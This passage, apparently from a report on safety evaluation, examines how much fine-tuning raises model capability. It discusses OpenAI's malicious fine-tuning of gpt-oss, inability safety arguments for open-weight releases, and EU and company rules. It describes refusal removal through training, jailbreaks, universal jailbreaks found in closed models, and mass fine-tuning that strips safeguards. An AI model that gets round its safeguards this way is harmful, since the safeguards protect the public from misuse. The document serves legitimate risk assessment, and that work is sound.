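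The same training had the opposite effect on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about sentences with two possible answers. The larger model gained 4.0 points, while the small one gained nothing. The small model started at 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and may have been too weak to learn the task. Li and Wagle conclude that fine-tuning helps small models and specialised tasks most, and that returns diminish for capable models on broad tests. Their two models differ in generation as well as size, so the experiment can't show whether generation or size explains the different gains.

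Code optimisation gives a cleaner comparison of sizes. In *Pattern-Driven Evaluation of LLM Code Optimization* (2026), Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B made the intended change to a program 29% of the time before fine-tuning and 96% after. The 32-billion-parameter version went from 68% to 95%. It could have gained at most 32 points, so it could not have matched the small model's 67-point gain. But the speed of the resulting programs has no such limit, and the small model improved more there too, from 2.3 to 18.0 times the original speed, against 9.7 to 15.7 for the larger one. The researchers infer that much of the gap between weak and strong models lay in carrying out an optimisation, more than in recognising which one to use.

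Zhao and colleagues found a different pattern. They trained five Qwen3 models in the same three stages, starting with continued pretraining on a 30-billion-token corpus, and tested them on two professional exams for fitness coaches, ACSM-EP and NSCA-CSCS.

| Qwen3 base | ACSM-EP gain, points | ACSM-EP errors removed | NSCA-CSCS gain, points | NSCA-CSCS errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 5.1 | 10% | 1.4 | 4% |
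| 8B | 5.2 | 11% | 8.9 | 29% |
| 14B | 5.9 | 14% | 6.6 | 25% |
| 32B | 6.5 | 22% | 5.5 | 25% |
| 30B-A3B | 10.6 | 28% | 9.7 | 42% |

On ACSM-EP, the gain from fine-tuning grew with model size. On NSCA-CSCS, it jumped between 4B and 8B and then declined in points, while the share of errors removed stayed fairly level. The model that gained the most on both exams was 30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. It has slightly fewer total parameters than the 32B model but gained far more, so network design mattered more here than size.

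On ACSM-EP, the 32B model gained more points from fine-tuning than the 8B model did, and fine-tuning removed twice the share of its errors. The headline figures in Zhao and colleagues' paper instead give each gain as a percentage of the untuned score. That gain is 10.09% for the 8B model and 9.29% for the 32B model, which a reader could take as a sign of diminishing returns.

Fine-tuning sometimes brings a small and a large model to about the same level. In *Can Large Language Models Automate the Refinement of Cellular Network Specifications?*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to find security weaknesses in the technical standards for mobile networks. In one task, a model sees a revision to a standard and must work out the reason for it. With five attempts at each of 200 cases, the untuned Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on about 60 and the untuned 70B on about 76. After fine-tuning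 on the same data, the two reached similar levels, so the larger model gained less on this task. In a harder task, finding the weakness without seeing the revision, the untuned models scored about 18 and 16, so similar final levels there imply similar gains.

Dong and colleagues take the convergence as evidence that data quality, more than model size, was the main limit. Training on the original expert notes, which were short and gave little reasoning, made the models worse. Adding fuller explanations written by other AI models improved them, and explanations from more capable models usually helped more. GPT-4o-mini also stayed ahead of both Llama models after fine-tuning on the same data, so the data could support better performance than the level the Llamas reached. An evaluator who sees a small and a large model perform equally well after fine-tuning should try better training data before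 concluding that the larger one has less to gain.

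## The gpt-oss study: a tuned model against its base and against other models

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with open weights on 5 August 2025. Before the release, its researchers trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, which *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls malicious fine-tuning. They compared the tuned copies with the untuned model and with other models, so the study has evidence on both questions that people merge in the BloombergGPT case.

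OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, a danger level in the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful extra help towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after strong fine-tuning. It also concludes that the release would not significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

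### How OpenAI tuned the model

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training infrastructure, data from the field and millions of dollars for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They started from a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b and trained it with the reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

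The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with requests it had learned to refuse. Its refusals of unsafe requests fell to near zero, and it kept its scores on general science questions. They then trained it in biology, using questions and expert material while it could browse the web, and in cybersecurity, using security puzzles with command-line tools and a browser.

In these puzzles, known as "capture the flag" challenges, the solver must find and exploit a weakness in a test system to recover hidden text. The team trained on 264 challenges, used a separate public set to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. It also blocked websites that contained solutions.

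### What tuning added in biology

The paper gives most of its scores only in charts. Papernotes, a website that automatically summarizes research papers, transcribes them on a page also titled *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The transcribed scores match the comparisons that Wallace and colleagues describe in words, except for a difference of about a point between gpt-oss and OpenAI's o3 model. Each column in the table adds one step to the column before it.

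| Test | Untuned, % | Refusals removed, % | Browsing added, % | Biology training added, % | Expert baseline, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge (practical know-how, multiple choice) | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 80 |
| Gryphon Free Response (long answers about biological threats) | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | about 20 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published lab protocols) | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 54 |
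| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished lab protocols) | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 36.4 |

The fully tuned model scored 7.7, 71.5, 1.7 and 2.7 points higher than the untuned one. The 71.5-point gain, on the Gryphon questions, is weak evidence of new knowledge because 62.5 of those points came from removing refusals. The untuned model scored zero on these questions because it refused to answer them.

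It also overstates headroom. When other open models refused the Gryphon questions, Wallace and colleagues used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) and repeated sampling to get answers, but they scored their own untuned model at zero without using either. A jailbroken gpt-oss might have come close to 62.5 with its weights unchanged, in which case the headroom on this test would be nearer 9 points than 71.5.

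Browsing raises a similar problem on the Tacit Knowledge test, where it added 8.4 points and the biology training added only 0.3. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss to use a browser before this study. If the released model would have gained as much from having a browser, fine-tuning added almost nothing on this test. But the team also trained the model further at browsing, so some of the 8.4 points may come from that training.

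The gains on the two protocol tests are small in absolute terms. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so a gain of 1.7 points is about two more right answers. TroubleshootingBench has 52 questions, so a gain of 2.7 points is between one and two more right answers.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran further tests with OpenAI. On three of them, adding the biology training to the copy with browsing had no visible benefit. According to Papernotes, its score went from 54.2% to 53.6% on human pathogens, from 48.5% to 48.8% on laboratory methods, and from 49.6% to 47.9% on rare expert knowledge.

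Wallace and colleagues likewise attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to browsing, both available to anyone who downloads the model.

### What tuning added in cybersecurity

Tuning slightly improved the model's results on the professional challenges, but the scores stayed within the untuned model's margin of error. Removing refusals and training with a browser had helped in biology but did little here. The untuned model never refused a task in these tests. Even after training with a browser, the model did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up useful information only 4% of the time.

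Most failures came from general weaknesses with long tasks. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on such work, and Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that more training on security puzzles made little difference. This fits the earlier point that a developer's post-training can achieve the easy gains before anyone else fine-tunes the model.

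Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions from a stronger internal model, and had gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps. Neither raised the score by more than four points. More attempts did help, but by a rough extrapolation, the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They think an attacker could feasibly make that many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably be deterred on a live system, where failed attempts can be noticed.

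The hardest test used five simulated networks in which a model had to chain several steps into a complete attack. Every model scored 0% without hints. This is good evidence that the models lack the ability, but it doesn't show whether tuning brought the tuned model closer to it. An evaluator could find out by scoring the intermediate steps.

### Tuned gpt-oss against o3 and other open models

The next table compares models. OpenAI's o3, a closed model, had its refusals removed and could browse. The three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, had neither a browser nor any extra training.

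| Test | Tuned gpt-oss, % | o3, % | DeepSeek R1, % | Kimi K2, % | Qwen3 Thinking, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | 75.7 | 76.9 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 67.8 |
| Gryphon Free Response | 71.5 | 72.0 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 76.8 |
| ProtocolQA | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 | 15.4 | 22.1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 16.7 |

Wallace and colleagues write that the tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge, but in the transcription o3 is 1.2 points ahead. o3 also ranks first in OpenAI's model card. For the card, OpenAI tested the release version of gpt-oss instead of the near-final checkpoint, which may explain the difference. Either way, the two models were about level on Tacit Knowledge and Gryphon, while o3 had a clear lead on both protocol tests.

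The tuned model performed about as well as o3 on average across SecureBio's tests. SecureBio still judged gpt-oss below o3 in reliability and depth after a wider assessment, which included attempts by its staff to get dangerous help from the model. In the model card, the tuned model scores 3 points below o3 on the professional cybersecurity challenges.

No open model led on every benchmark. Two of the three untuned rivals scored above tuned gpt-oss on Gryphon, though within the margin of error, and Kimi K2 came within about a point of it on Tacit Knowledge. The main exception is TroubleshootingBench, where Wallace and colleagues report that both the tuned and the untuned gpt-oss did significantly better than all three rivals. The benchmark's protocols cannot be found online, so this lead is unlikely to come from memorised answers.

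### What each conclusion rests on

The conclusion that gpt-oss stayed below High depends on the tuned model's scores, regardless of how much tuning raised them. OpenAI compared models to judge where the threshold lies. The company had already judged o3 to be below High, so a tuned gpt-oss that does no better than o3 should be below it too. This inference holds only if the tests rank the models by how dangerous they are. Expert scores give a second reference point, but the results vary by test. The tuned model far exceeded the experts on Gryphon, came close to them on Tacit Knowledge and reached about half their score on ProtocolQA.

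The conclusion that gpt-oss did not substantially advance open models is based entirely on comparisons across models, mostly between tuned gpt-oss and untuned rivals. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates what the rivals could do. Tuning the rivals would not weaken the conclusion, because fine-tuning can't lower a model's best reachable score. If untuned Kimi K2 nearly matches tuned gpt-oss, a tuned Kimi K2 can at least do the same. But if OpenAI's tuning fell well short of what gpt-oss could reach, the comparison would underestimate gpt-oss as well.

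This conclusion also depends on when the models were compared. OpenAI initially used DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main open model for comparison, and SecureBio found that tuned gpt-oss generally did better than an untuned version of that model. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the tests, and OpenAI says these models were good enough that gpt-oss no longer advanced the state of the art by much. Their release did not change the tuned model's abilities.

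In the version of the study published at the ICLR conference in 2026, Wallace and colleagues write that they believe the "net new harm" from the release is limited, which is a claim about marginal risk. In the 2025 version, they also warn that a series of open releases, each only slightly ahead of the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step.

### METR's review

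OpenAI asked SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to review the method. METR made 17 recommendations, six of which it rated high urgency. Seven of the 17 concerned elicitation, six were requests for additional tests, three were requests for other information and one was a proposed safeguard.

The review was narrow in scope, as OpenAI asked for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR first saw a draft with results from tuning o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models, and OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after receiving the reviewers' comments. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the account METR published. METR says that it made one edit at OpenAI's request, removing a reference to an unpublished draft, and that its conclusions did not change.

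Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA. It was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not outscored the experts, so a model's ProtocolQA score seemed especially important to whether OpenAI would classify it as High. An early version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. OpenAI also added training on finding errors in protocols, to target the skill on which the model trailed the experts.

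METR's other high-urgency requests, and OpenAI's responses, were:

- To show how scores change with more computing power per question. OpenAI added plots, which for biology showed no benefit from taking a majority vote over more answers.
- To state what resources the assumed attacker has. The paper now does so.
- To separate failures caused by refusals from failures caused by lack of ability. OpenAI added results for a copy with only its refusals removed, which is why the table of biology scores can be split into steps.
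- To publish clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI did not. It told METR that it had internal thresholds for biology, fixed in advance, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

OpenAI's model card lists nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted. METR counts eight, including five of the six high-urgency ones, and considers its request for clear criteria only partly met. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all reviewers.

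The missing criteria weaken the conclusion about High more than anything else in the review. Outsiders know that tuned gpt-oss scored 28.2% on ProtocolQA, but they don't know what score would have worried OpenAI. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold, so a result slightly below o3 may leave little margin for error.

### How close the tuning came to the model's limit

OpenAI had better training methods than most attackers, which makes its failure to reach High fairly strong evidence. But its tuned scores are lower bounds on what the model could reach, and Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why the scores may have fallen short. Their training sets were small and covered the skills unevenly. The cyber set, for example, had plenty of cryptography but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were also basic, and other researchers have had better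 results by dividing a long task among several agents.

In one high-urgency recommendation, the reviewers asked OpenAI to let the model make several attempts in every evaluation and keep the best. OpenAI tried a version of this in cybersecurity but declined to do it everywhere because it expected little further gain.

The study's largest gap is that the team never tested whether continued pretraining could restore the knowledge missing from gpt-oss. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the model's pre-training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. The team acknowledges that putting back the filtered documents might raise scores further. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model can already do, so it is a poor substitute for training on the missing text.

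Wallace and colleagues offer some evidence that the missing text matters little. They removed the refusals from o4-mini, which scores about the same as gpt-oss on general tests but did not have its biology data reduced in the same way. The two models did about equally well in biology. Wallace and colleagues take this as a sign that more biology pretraining may not give attackers quick gains. This again uses a comparison between models to infer how much one of them could still improve. The models differ in other ways that could hide an effect, and if o4-mini's developers filtered out the same hazardous documents, the comparison can't show what those documents would add. Training gpt-oss on biology text and testing it again would answer the question directly.

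METR notes that the threat model it was asked to consider leaves out actors with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. For example, a biology start-up could retrain the model heavily for its own work and then publish the weights. A malicious user could start from that version without paying for most of the training.

### Tests of later open-weight models

Thinking Machines, the company behind the Tinker training service, ran a related test on Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that it released with open weights in July 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company fine-tuned Inkling and a smaller version to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks. The company found no new uplift and judged both models comparable to existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested the models before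 release, and one, FAR.AI, covered the same fields.

The company gives no scores, and the training it describes only removed refusals. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) likewise refers to "refusal-suppressed variants". This training corresponds to the second column of the gpt-oss biology table, where the model scored 2 to 9 points below the fully tuned copy. Some of that difference came from browsing, but the Inkling test does not show what Inkling could learn from specialist data. This matters because Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) presents the model as a good base for customisation and offers it for fine-tuning on Tinker.

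The conclusion about marginal risk is easier to accept. In the company's own results, the open-weight GLM 5.2 scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and Inkling scored 63.8%, so someone looking for a model to tune for hacking would probably not choose Inkling first.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assesses Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter coding model, only by comparing it with gpt-oss-120b and two other open models. On 40 security challenges, with ten attempts at each, Code World Model solved 10 and gpt-oss-120b solved 11. Meta concluded that an open release was unlikely to add meaningful risk. It did not test malicious fine-tuning, though it said it would explore such tests in future, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. OpenAI assumed a much stronger attacker.

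Meta also reported that in several cases gpt-oss-120b gave general advice on how to solve a challenge without trying to carry it out, which Meta calls possible "soft refusals". In its own cyber tests, OpenAI had reported that the untuned model never refused. The two companies used different tests, so both may be right, but an evaluator who counts only open refusals could mistake soft refusals for inability.

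Outside the companies, support for the idea has grown faster than agreement on how to do it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls for treating tests under adversarial fine-tuning as "a necessary step for open-weight release". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) agrees that a worst-case assessment must consider malicious fine-tuning, but says it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

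The models that need such tests have also become stronger. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* puts GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5. OpenAI's result for gpt-oss-120b, a 2025 model that scored below o3 in most of the company's tests, is therefore no evidence about how far someone could tune GLM-5.2. The same goes for recent Kimi and DeepSeek models, Mistral Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo. Before relying on any of them as a safe baseline, an evaluator should check whether its developer trained that model in the dangerous field and published the scores.

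## Writing and checking the fine-tuning step of an inability argument

Suppose a developer wants to release a base model B and argues that it cannot reach a capability threshold T. The argument needs three premises:

1. B scores below T on the test tasks.
2. The tests drew out what B can already do, so its score is close to P(B), its best untuned score.
3. No fine-tuning within reach of the relevant actors lifts B over T. In other words, F(B) stays below T for every budget those actors have.

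All three also assume that a model that fails the tests would fail at the real attack.

Since F(B) is never below P(B), a proof of the third premise would make the first two unnecessary. But a tuned score is only a lower bound on F(B), so a score below T supports the third premise only to the extent that the training was a serious attempt. An author has to describe the training in enough detail for a reviewer to judge this.

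### What the published templates require

Clymer and colleagues set out the standard form of an inability argument in *Safety Cases*. A red team (testers who play the attacker) lists ways in which someone could cause a catastrophe with the model. It then designs proxy tasks that are safe to run and easier than the real plan. The developer must show that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning, that fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability if it is there, and that the inability will last under later changes.

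Fine-tuning on human demonstrations can miss an ability if the model can do the task by a different route from the one demonstrated, if the examples are too few or too similar, or if the training fails for technical reasons. A sufficiently advanced model might also resist the training. Clymer and colleagues still treat failure after training on demonstrations as better evidence of inability than failure after reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning doesn't directly teach a model to look for better strategies. They wrote this in March 2024, before reinforcement learning became the usual way to build reasoning models, and a careful team would now try both methods.

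To account for later modification, they suggest either monitoring the model's capabilities after release or forecasting them and showing a comfortable margin of safety. Monitoring works only if the developer still controls the weights and can withdraw the model, so the argument for an open-weight release has to rely on the forecast and the margin.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out the form in detail for hacking. In its example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, and the model crosses the threshold if it raises the non-expert's performance to that of the next tier of attacker, a "Cybersecurity Apprentice". The paper attaches "defeaters" to the claims, which are reasons the evidence might not support them.

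In this template, fine-tuning is evidence that the testers elicited the model's abilities properly. One defeater is that a nation state may have better training data than the testers, such as a private database of vulnerabilities. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the threshold conservatively to allow for this. They also say testers should keep improving the prompts, tools and training until the returns diminish, and ideally should not stop while they know of a method that would predictably bring a large improvement.

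An author who adapts the template to an open-weight release should make resistance to later fine-tuning a separate claim, as Clymer and colleagues do. Otherwise a reader may take one tuning run, done to check the elicitation, as proof that nobody else could do better.

### Why obsolescence supports none of the premises

| Premise | Evidence that would support it | What a generalist's win over a specialist adds |
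|---|---|---|
| B scores below T | B's own score on tests of the dangerous field | Nothing, if another model won. If B won, a minimum for its score in the specialist's field |
| The tests drew out B's ability | Careful prompting, good tools, repeated attempts and ways round refusals | Nothing about how much higher B could score |
| Fine-tuning cannot lift B over T | Serious attempts to fine-tune B, with a stated budget and the trend as the budget grows | Nothing, because the comparison tests B untuned or not at all |

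If B is the generalist that won, the result counts slightly against the inability argument. It shows that B is at least as good as the old specialist at something, and an inability argument needs an upper limit on what B can do.

### A worked example

Suppose the threshold is 70 and B scores 55 untuned. A team fine-tunes B using several methods, with a largest computing budget of €100,000, and the best version scores 63. Near that budget, each doubling of tuning compute added 3 points. If the trend continues and cost is proportional to compute, the scores will be as follows.

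| Tuning budget | Score |
|---|---|
| €100,000 | 63 (measured) |
| €200,000 | 66 |
| €400,000 | 69 |
| €800,000 | 72 |

The tuned model is 7 points below the threshold. Closing that gap takes 7/3 doublings of compute, or about five times what the team used, and a buyer could do it for about €500,000. A developer who reports only the untuned score appears to have a margin of 15 points.

This team stopped too early under Goemans and colleagues' stopping rule, because it knows a method that predictably adds points. It should spend more if it can, and otherwise publish the trend along with the score.

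The forecast is uncertain. At 2 points per doubling, the model would need about 11 times the original compute to reach 70, and at 4 points it would need about 3.4 times. The gains might also level off before 70, or a better method might reach 70 on the original budget. The score of 63 also has a margin of error. If the true score is 66, the model would reach 70 at about €250,000.

Suppose another company releases a closed general model that scores 85 on the same test. B still scores 55 untuned and 63 after tuning, and gains 3 points per doubling. Even if the new model has made every specialist in the field obsolete, bringing B to 70 takes the same resources as it did before the release.

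These results support only the claim that, as of the test date, B is likely to stay below 70 if someone spends up to €200,000 fine-tuning it with the methods and kinds of data that the team tried. At that budget the forecast is 66, or 69 if the measured score was 3 points too low. The claim doesn't cover an actor with €800,000 or much better data.

To decide whether such an actor matters, the author has to say who the attackers are. The author could borrow a definition from the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its rules on protecting models from theft describe non-state outside attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. If such a group spent its money on fine-tuning B instead, it could pay for the third doubling, and the inability argument would fail against it unless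 the gains level off.

The claim also needs a date, because the same money will buy more later. If the compute available for €100,000 doubled every year, that budget would bring B to 70 in about two years and four months. The team should retest before then if any of these things happens:

- Someone publishes a better dataset for the field or a more efficient training method.
- A stronger model becomes available whose answers people can use as training data.
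- New tools or more computing per answer raise B's untuned score.
- An outside fine-tune of B scores above the forecast for its budget.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that developers in other safety-critical industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until they decommission the system. Nobody can decommission an open-weight model, since copies stay in use. Developers can still use retest results to warn defenders and inform the decision about the next model, though retesting can't undo the release.

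### If a stronger model is already available

A defender of the release can accept all these figures and still argue that releasing B would add little danger, because an attacker would use the model that already scores 85 instead of paying €800,000 to bring B to 72.

This is a marginal-risk argument. Its claim is that even a dangerous B would make little difference, so it no longer depends on B staying below the threshold. That can be a good reason to release a model, and OpenAI gave a version of it for gpt-oss. But the argument needs evidence about what attackers can do with the stronger model, and a leaderboard score of 85 is very little evidence of that.

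The attacker must have access to the stronger model. The Chinese company Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company then offered the model only to selected security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also delayed releasing the weights because of the cyber risk. While those limits lasted, the model's scores were a poor guide to what an ordinary criminal could do.

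**Safeguards.** A model that refuses dangerous requests gives an attacker less help than its test score suggests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) rates Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards for Astra's release, and an attacker who uses the public version has to get past them.

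Safeguards can vary widely between models, according to The Next Web. When the nonprofit SaferAI tested Claude Opus 4.7, the model refused so often that the testers could not finish their cyber benchmark. The open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. FAR.AI did find hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a company can patch a model it hosts, so an attacker can't count on a jailbreak continuing to work.

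An attacker can fine-tune an open-weight model in private, whereas the owner of a closed model can refuse to offer fine-tuning or check the training data. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so protection against tampering can only increase the resources an attacker needs.

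The fair comparison is therefore between the best that an attacker could do with B and the best that the same attacker could already do with something else, on the same budget. Let A be an open-weight model that people can already download. If A's untuned score is at least as high as anything B can reach within that budget, then

F(A) ≥ P(A) ≥ F(B)

and B adds no new level of ability in that field. It could still add risk by being cheaper to run. A closed model that scores 85 behind strong safeguards doesn't support the same conclusion, because the attacker may not be able to use most of that ability.

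A general score is not enough to judge how strong a model is in the dangerous field. On a general index of nine evaluations, GLM-5.3 scored 60, behind Claude Opus 5 at 63 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 61. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known vulnerabilities, it scored 84.5% and beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Anyone who judged its hacking ability from the general index would have ranked it too low. Its cyber training may explain the difference, but nobody can calculate the gain without a score from before that training.

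### How far open models were behind in 2026

The marginal-risk argument is strongest when the alternative is an open-weight model, so the gap between open and closed models matters. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models were 6 to 12 months behind. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found a smaller gap for GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026. The model was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

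Security firms disagreed about how close GLM-5.2 was to the leading models, partly because they tested different things. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Graphistry and Semgrep found it on par with leading US models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that, on longer tasks, the model often completed the early stages of multi-step attack scenarios but solved none of the challenges, and that it solved none of the open-ended research problems. Irregular placed it in the same range as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 but judged it less reliable.

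The UK AI Security Institute saw a similar pattern on one simulated network, where GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then stalled. The gap between open and closed models was larger on simulated networks than on narrow cyber tasks, though the institute had fewer networks than tasks and treats this result as weaker evidence. It also couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

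That uncertainty gives an evaluator a reason to try fine-tuning. If the model can already do each step and mainly fails to keep going, training on long tasks might help a lot.

A developer's own figures are a poor basis for the comparison. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but in its full assessment CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on one software test. CAISI had written that test itself, so the questions could not have leaked into the training data. An author who overrates the existing open model will understate what a new release adds.

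### Two errors that survive the correction

An author who has dropped the argument from obsolescence may still misuse good evidence about fine-tuning.

Results from finance or medicine may not hold in a dangerous field. Continued pretraining added little in the medical comparisons described earlier, but it could add much more to a model whose developer has removed texts about biological weapons. Casper and colleagues report that filtering the pretraining data has significantly reduced some models' knowledge of biological risks, while OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss had little effect. Someone writing an inability argument therefore can't assume that filtering removed the knowledge or that it failed to.

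The mistake can also exaggerate the danger. Bridgewater's large gain, which depended on its investors' private judgements, doesn't show that someone with a few security manuals would get a similar gain in hacking. Results from finance and medicine can help evaluators choose which methods to try, but measuring the gain requires tests in the dangerous field.

How long a specialist stays ahead depends on its final score and on how fast general models improve, so a large measured gain from fine-tuning doesn't show that its lead will last. Suppose fine-tuning raises an old base model from 30 to 70. If the next general model scores 75 untuned, it beats the specialist despite the 40-point gain. Another specialist might gain only 5 points, from 80 to 85, and keep its lead for years because general models are improving slowly at that task.

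A large gain from fine-tuning may even shorten the specialist's lead over general models, because a company that sees a kind of training work well can include it in its next general model. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in general models increasingly come from work after the initial training, including refining them for specific tasks.

### What EU rules require

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable general models, those with what the Act calls systemic risk. Several of its provisions bear directly on the fine-tuning step:

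- Developers must use state-of-the-art elicitation, and the Code names fine-tuning as one of the methods. They must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model.
- When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment.
- Their report to the EU's AI Office must state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.
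- They must update the report if they have reason to think the justification has been seriously undermined, for example because further training, new tools or more computing per answer have changed what the model can do.

A realistic attacker can fine-tune an open-weight model, so a developer who follows the Code should fine-tune it too, with resources that match the attacker's. The claim in the worked example already contains most of what the report needs.

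The Code also lets a developer skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and must have no known feature that would materially increase the risk. The developer must also know the reference model well and have access to details that include its weights, so a competitor's closed model that scores 85 will rarely qualify as the reference. A developer making this comparison should still check that the new model isn't easier to fine-tune than the reference, because benchmark scores from untuned models don't measure that.

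A separate exemption lifts the rules on protecting a model from theft if anyone can download a more capable model. This is marginal-risk reasoning, and it compares the model with one that attackers can actually get.

People who fine-tune someone else's model have far fewer duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they become the provider of a general-purpose model only in exceptional cases, when their training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Even then, they need to document only their own changes and new data. The guidance is not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on it and has had the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields, if the original compute is unknown, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations.

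This limit measures the size of the training run, which is a poor guide to how much the model's ability changes. If the team in the worked example used 0.1% of B's original training compute, the third doubling would take the model over the danger threshold at 0.8%, far below the one-third limit. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge describes seeing institutions quickly and materially change the capabilities of open-weight models by fine-tuning them, even with fairly small datasets. The original developer can't assume that whoever fine-tunes the model will assess it again.

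### What the companies' own frameworks add

OpenAI assessed gpt-oss under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, welcomed the update but objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. OpenAI ran such tests on gpt-oss four months later, so a company may do more than its policy requires. A reviewer should look for the tests themselves rather than take a framework as evidence that they happened.

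In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit the EU Code and California's law on frontier AI, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework too, after Astra came close to its Critical level in cybersecurity.

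Google DeepMind and Anthropic have their own frameworks, and these documents change often. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. An inability argument should cite the version in force on the release date. The reviewer can then check whether that version requires fine-tuning before release, which attackers the fine-tuning has to match, and what triggers a new test.

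Published test reports show what the companies did. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the elicitation practices of eight developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with the Code's requirement. Some of the methods it records give a model more computing power or several attempts at a question. These methods help establish the untuned score, but they can't replace a fine-tuning run.

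The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing some closed frontier models for cyber risk. The Next Web reports that the framework so far does not cover open models, for which the fine-tuning step matters most.

### A reviewer's checklist

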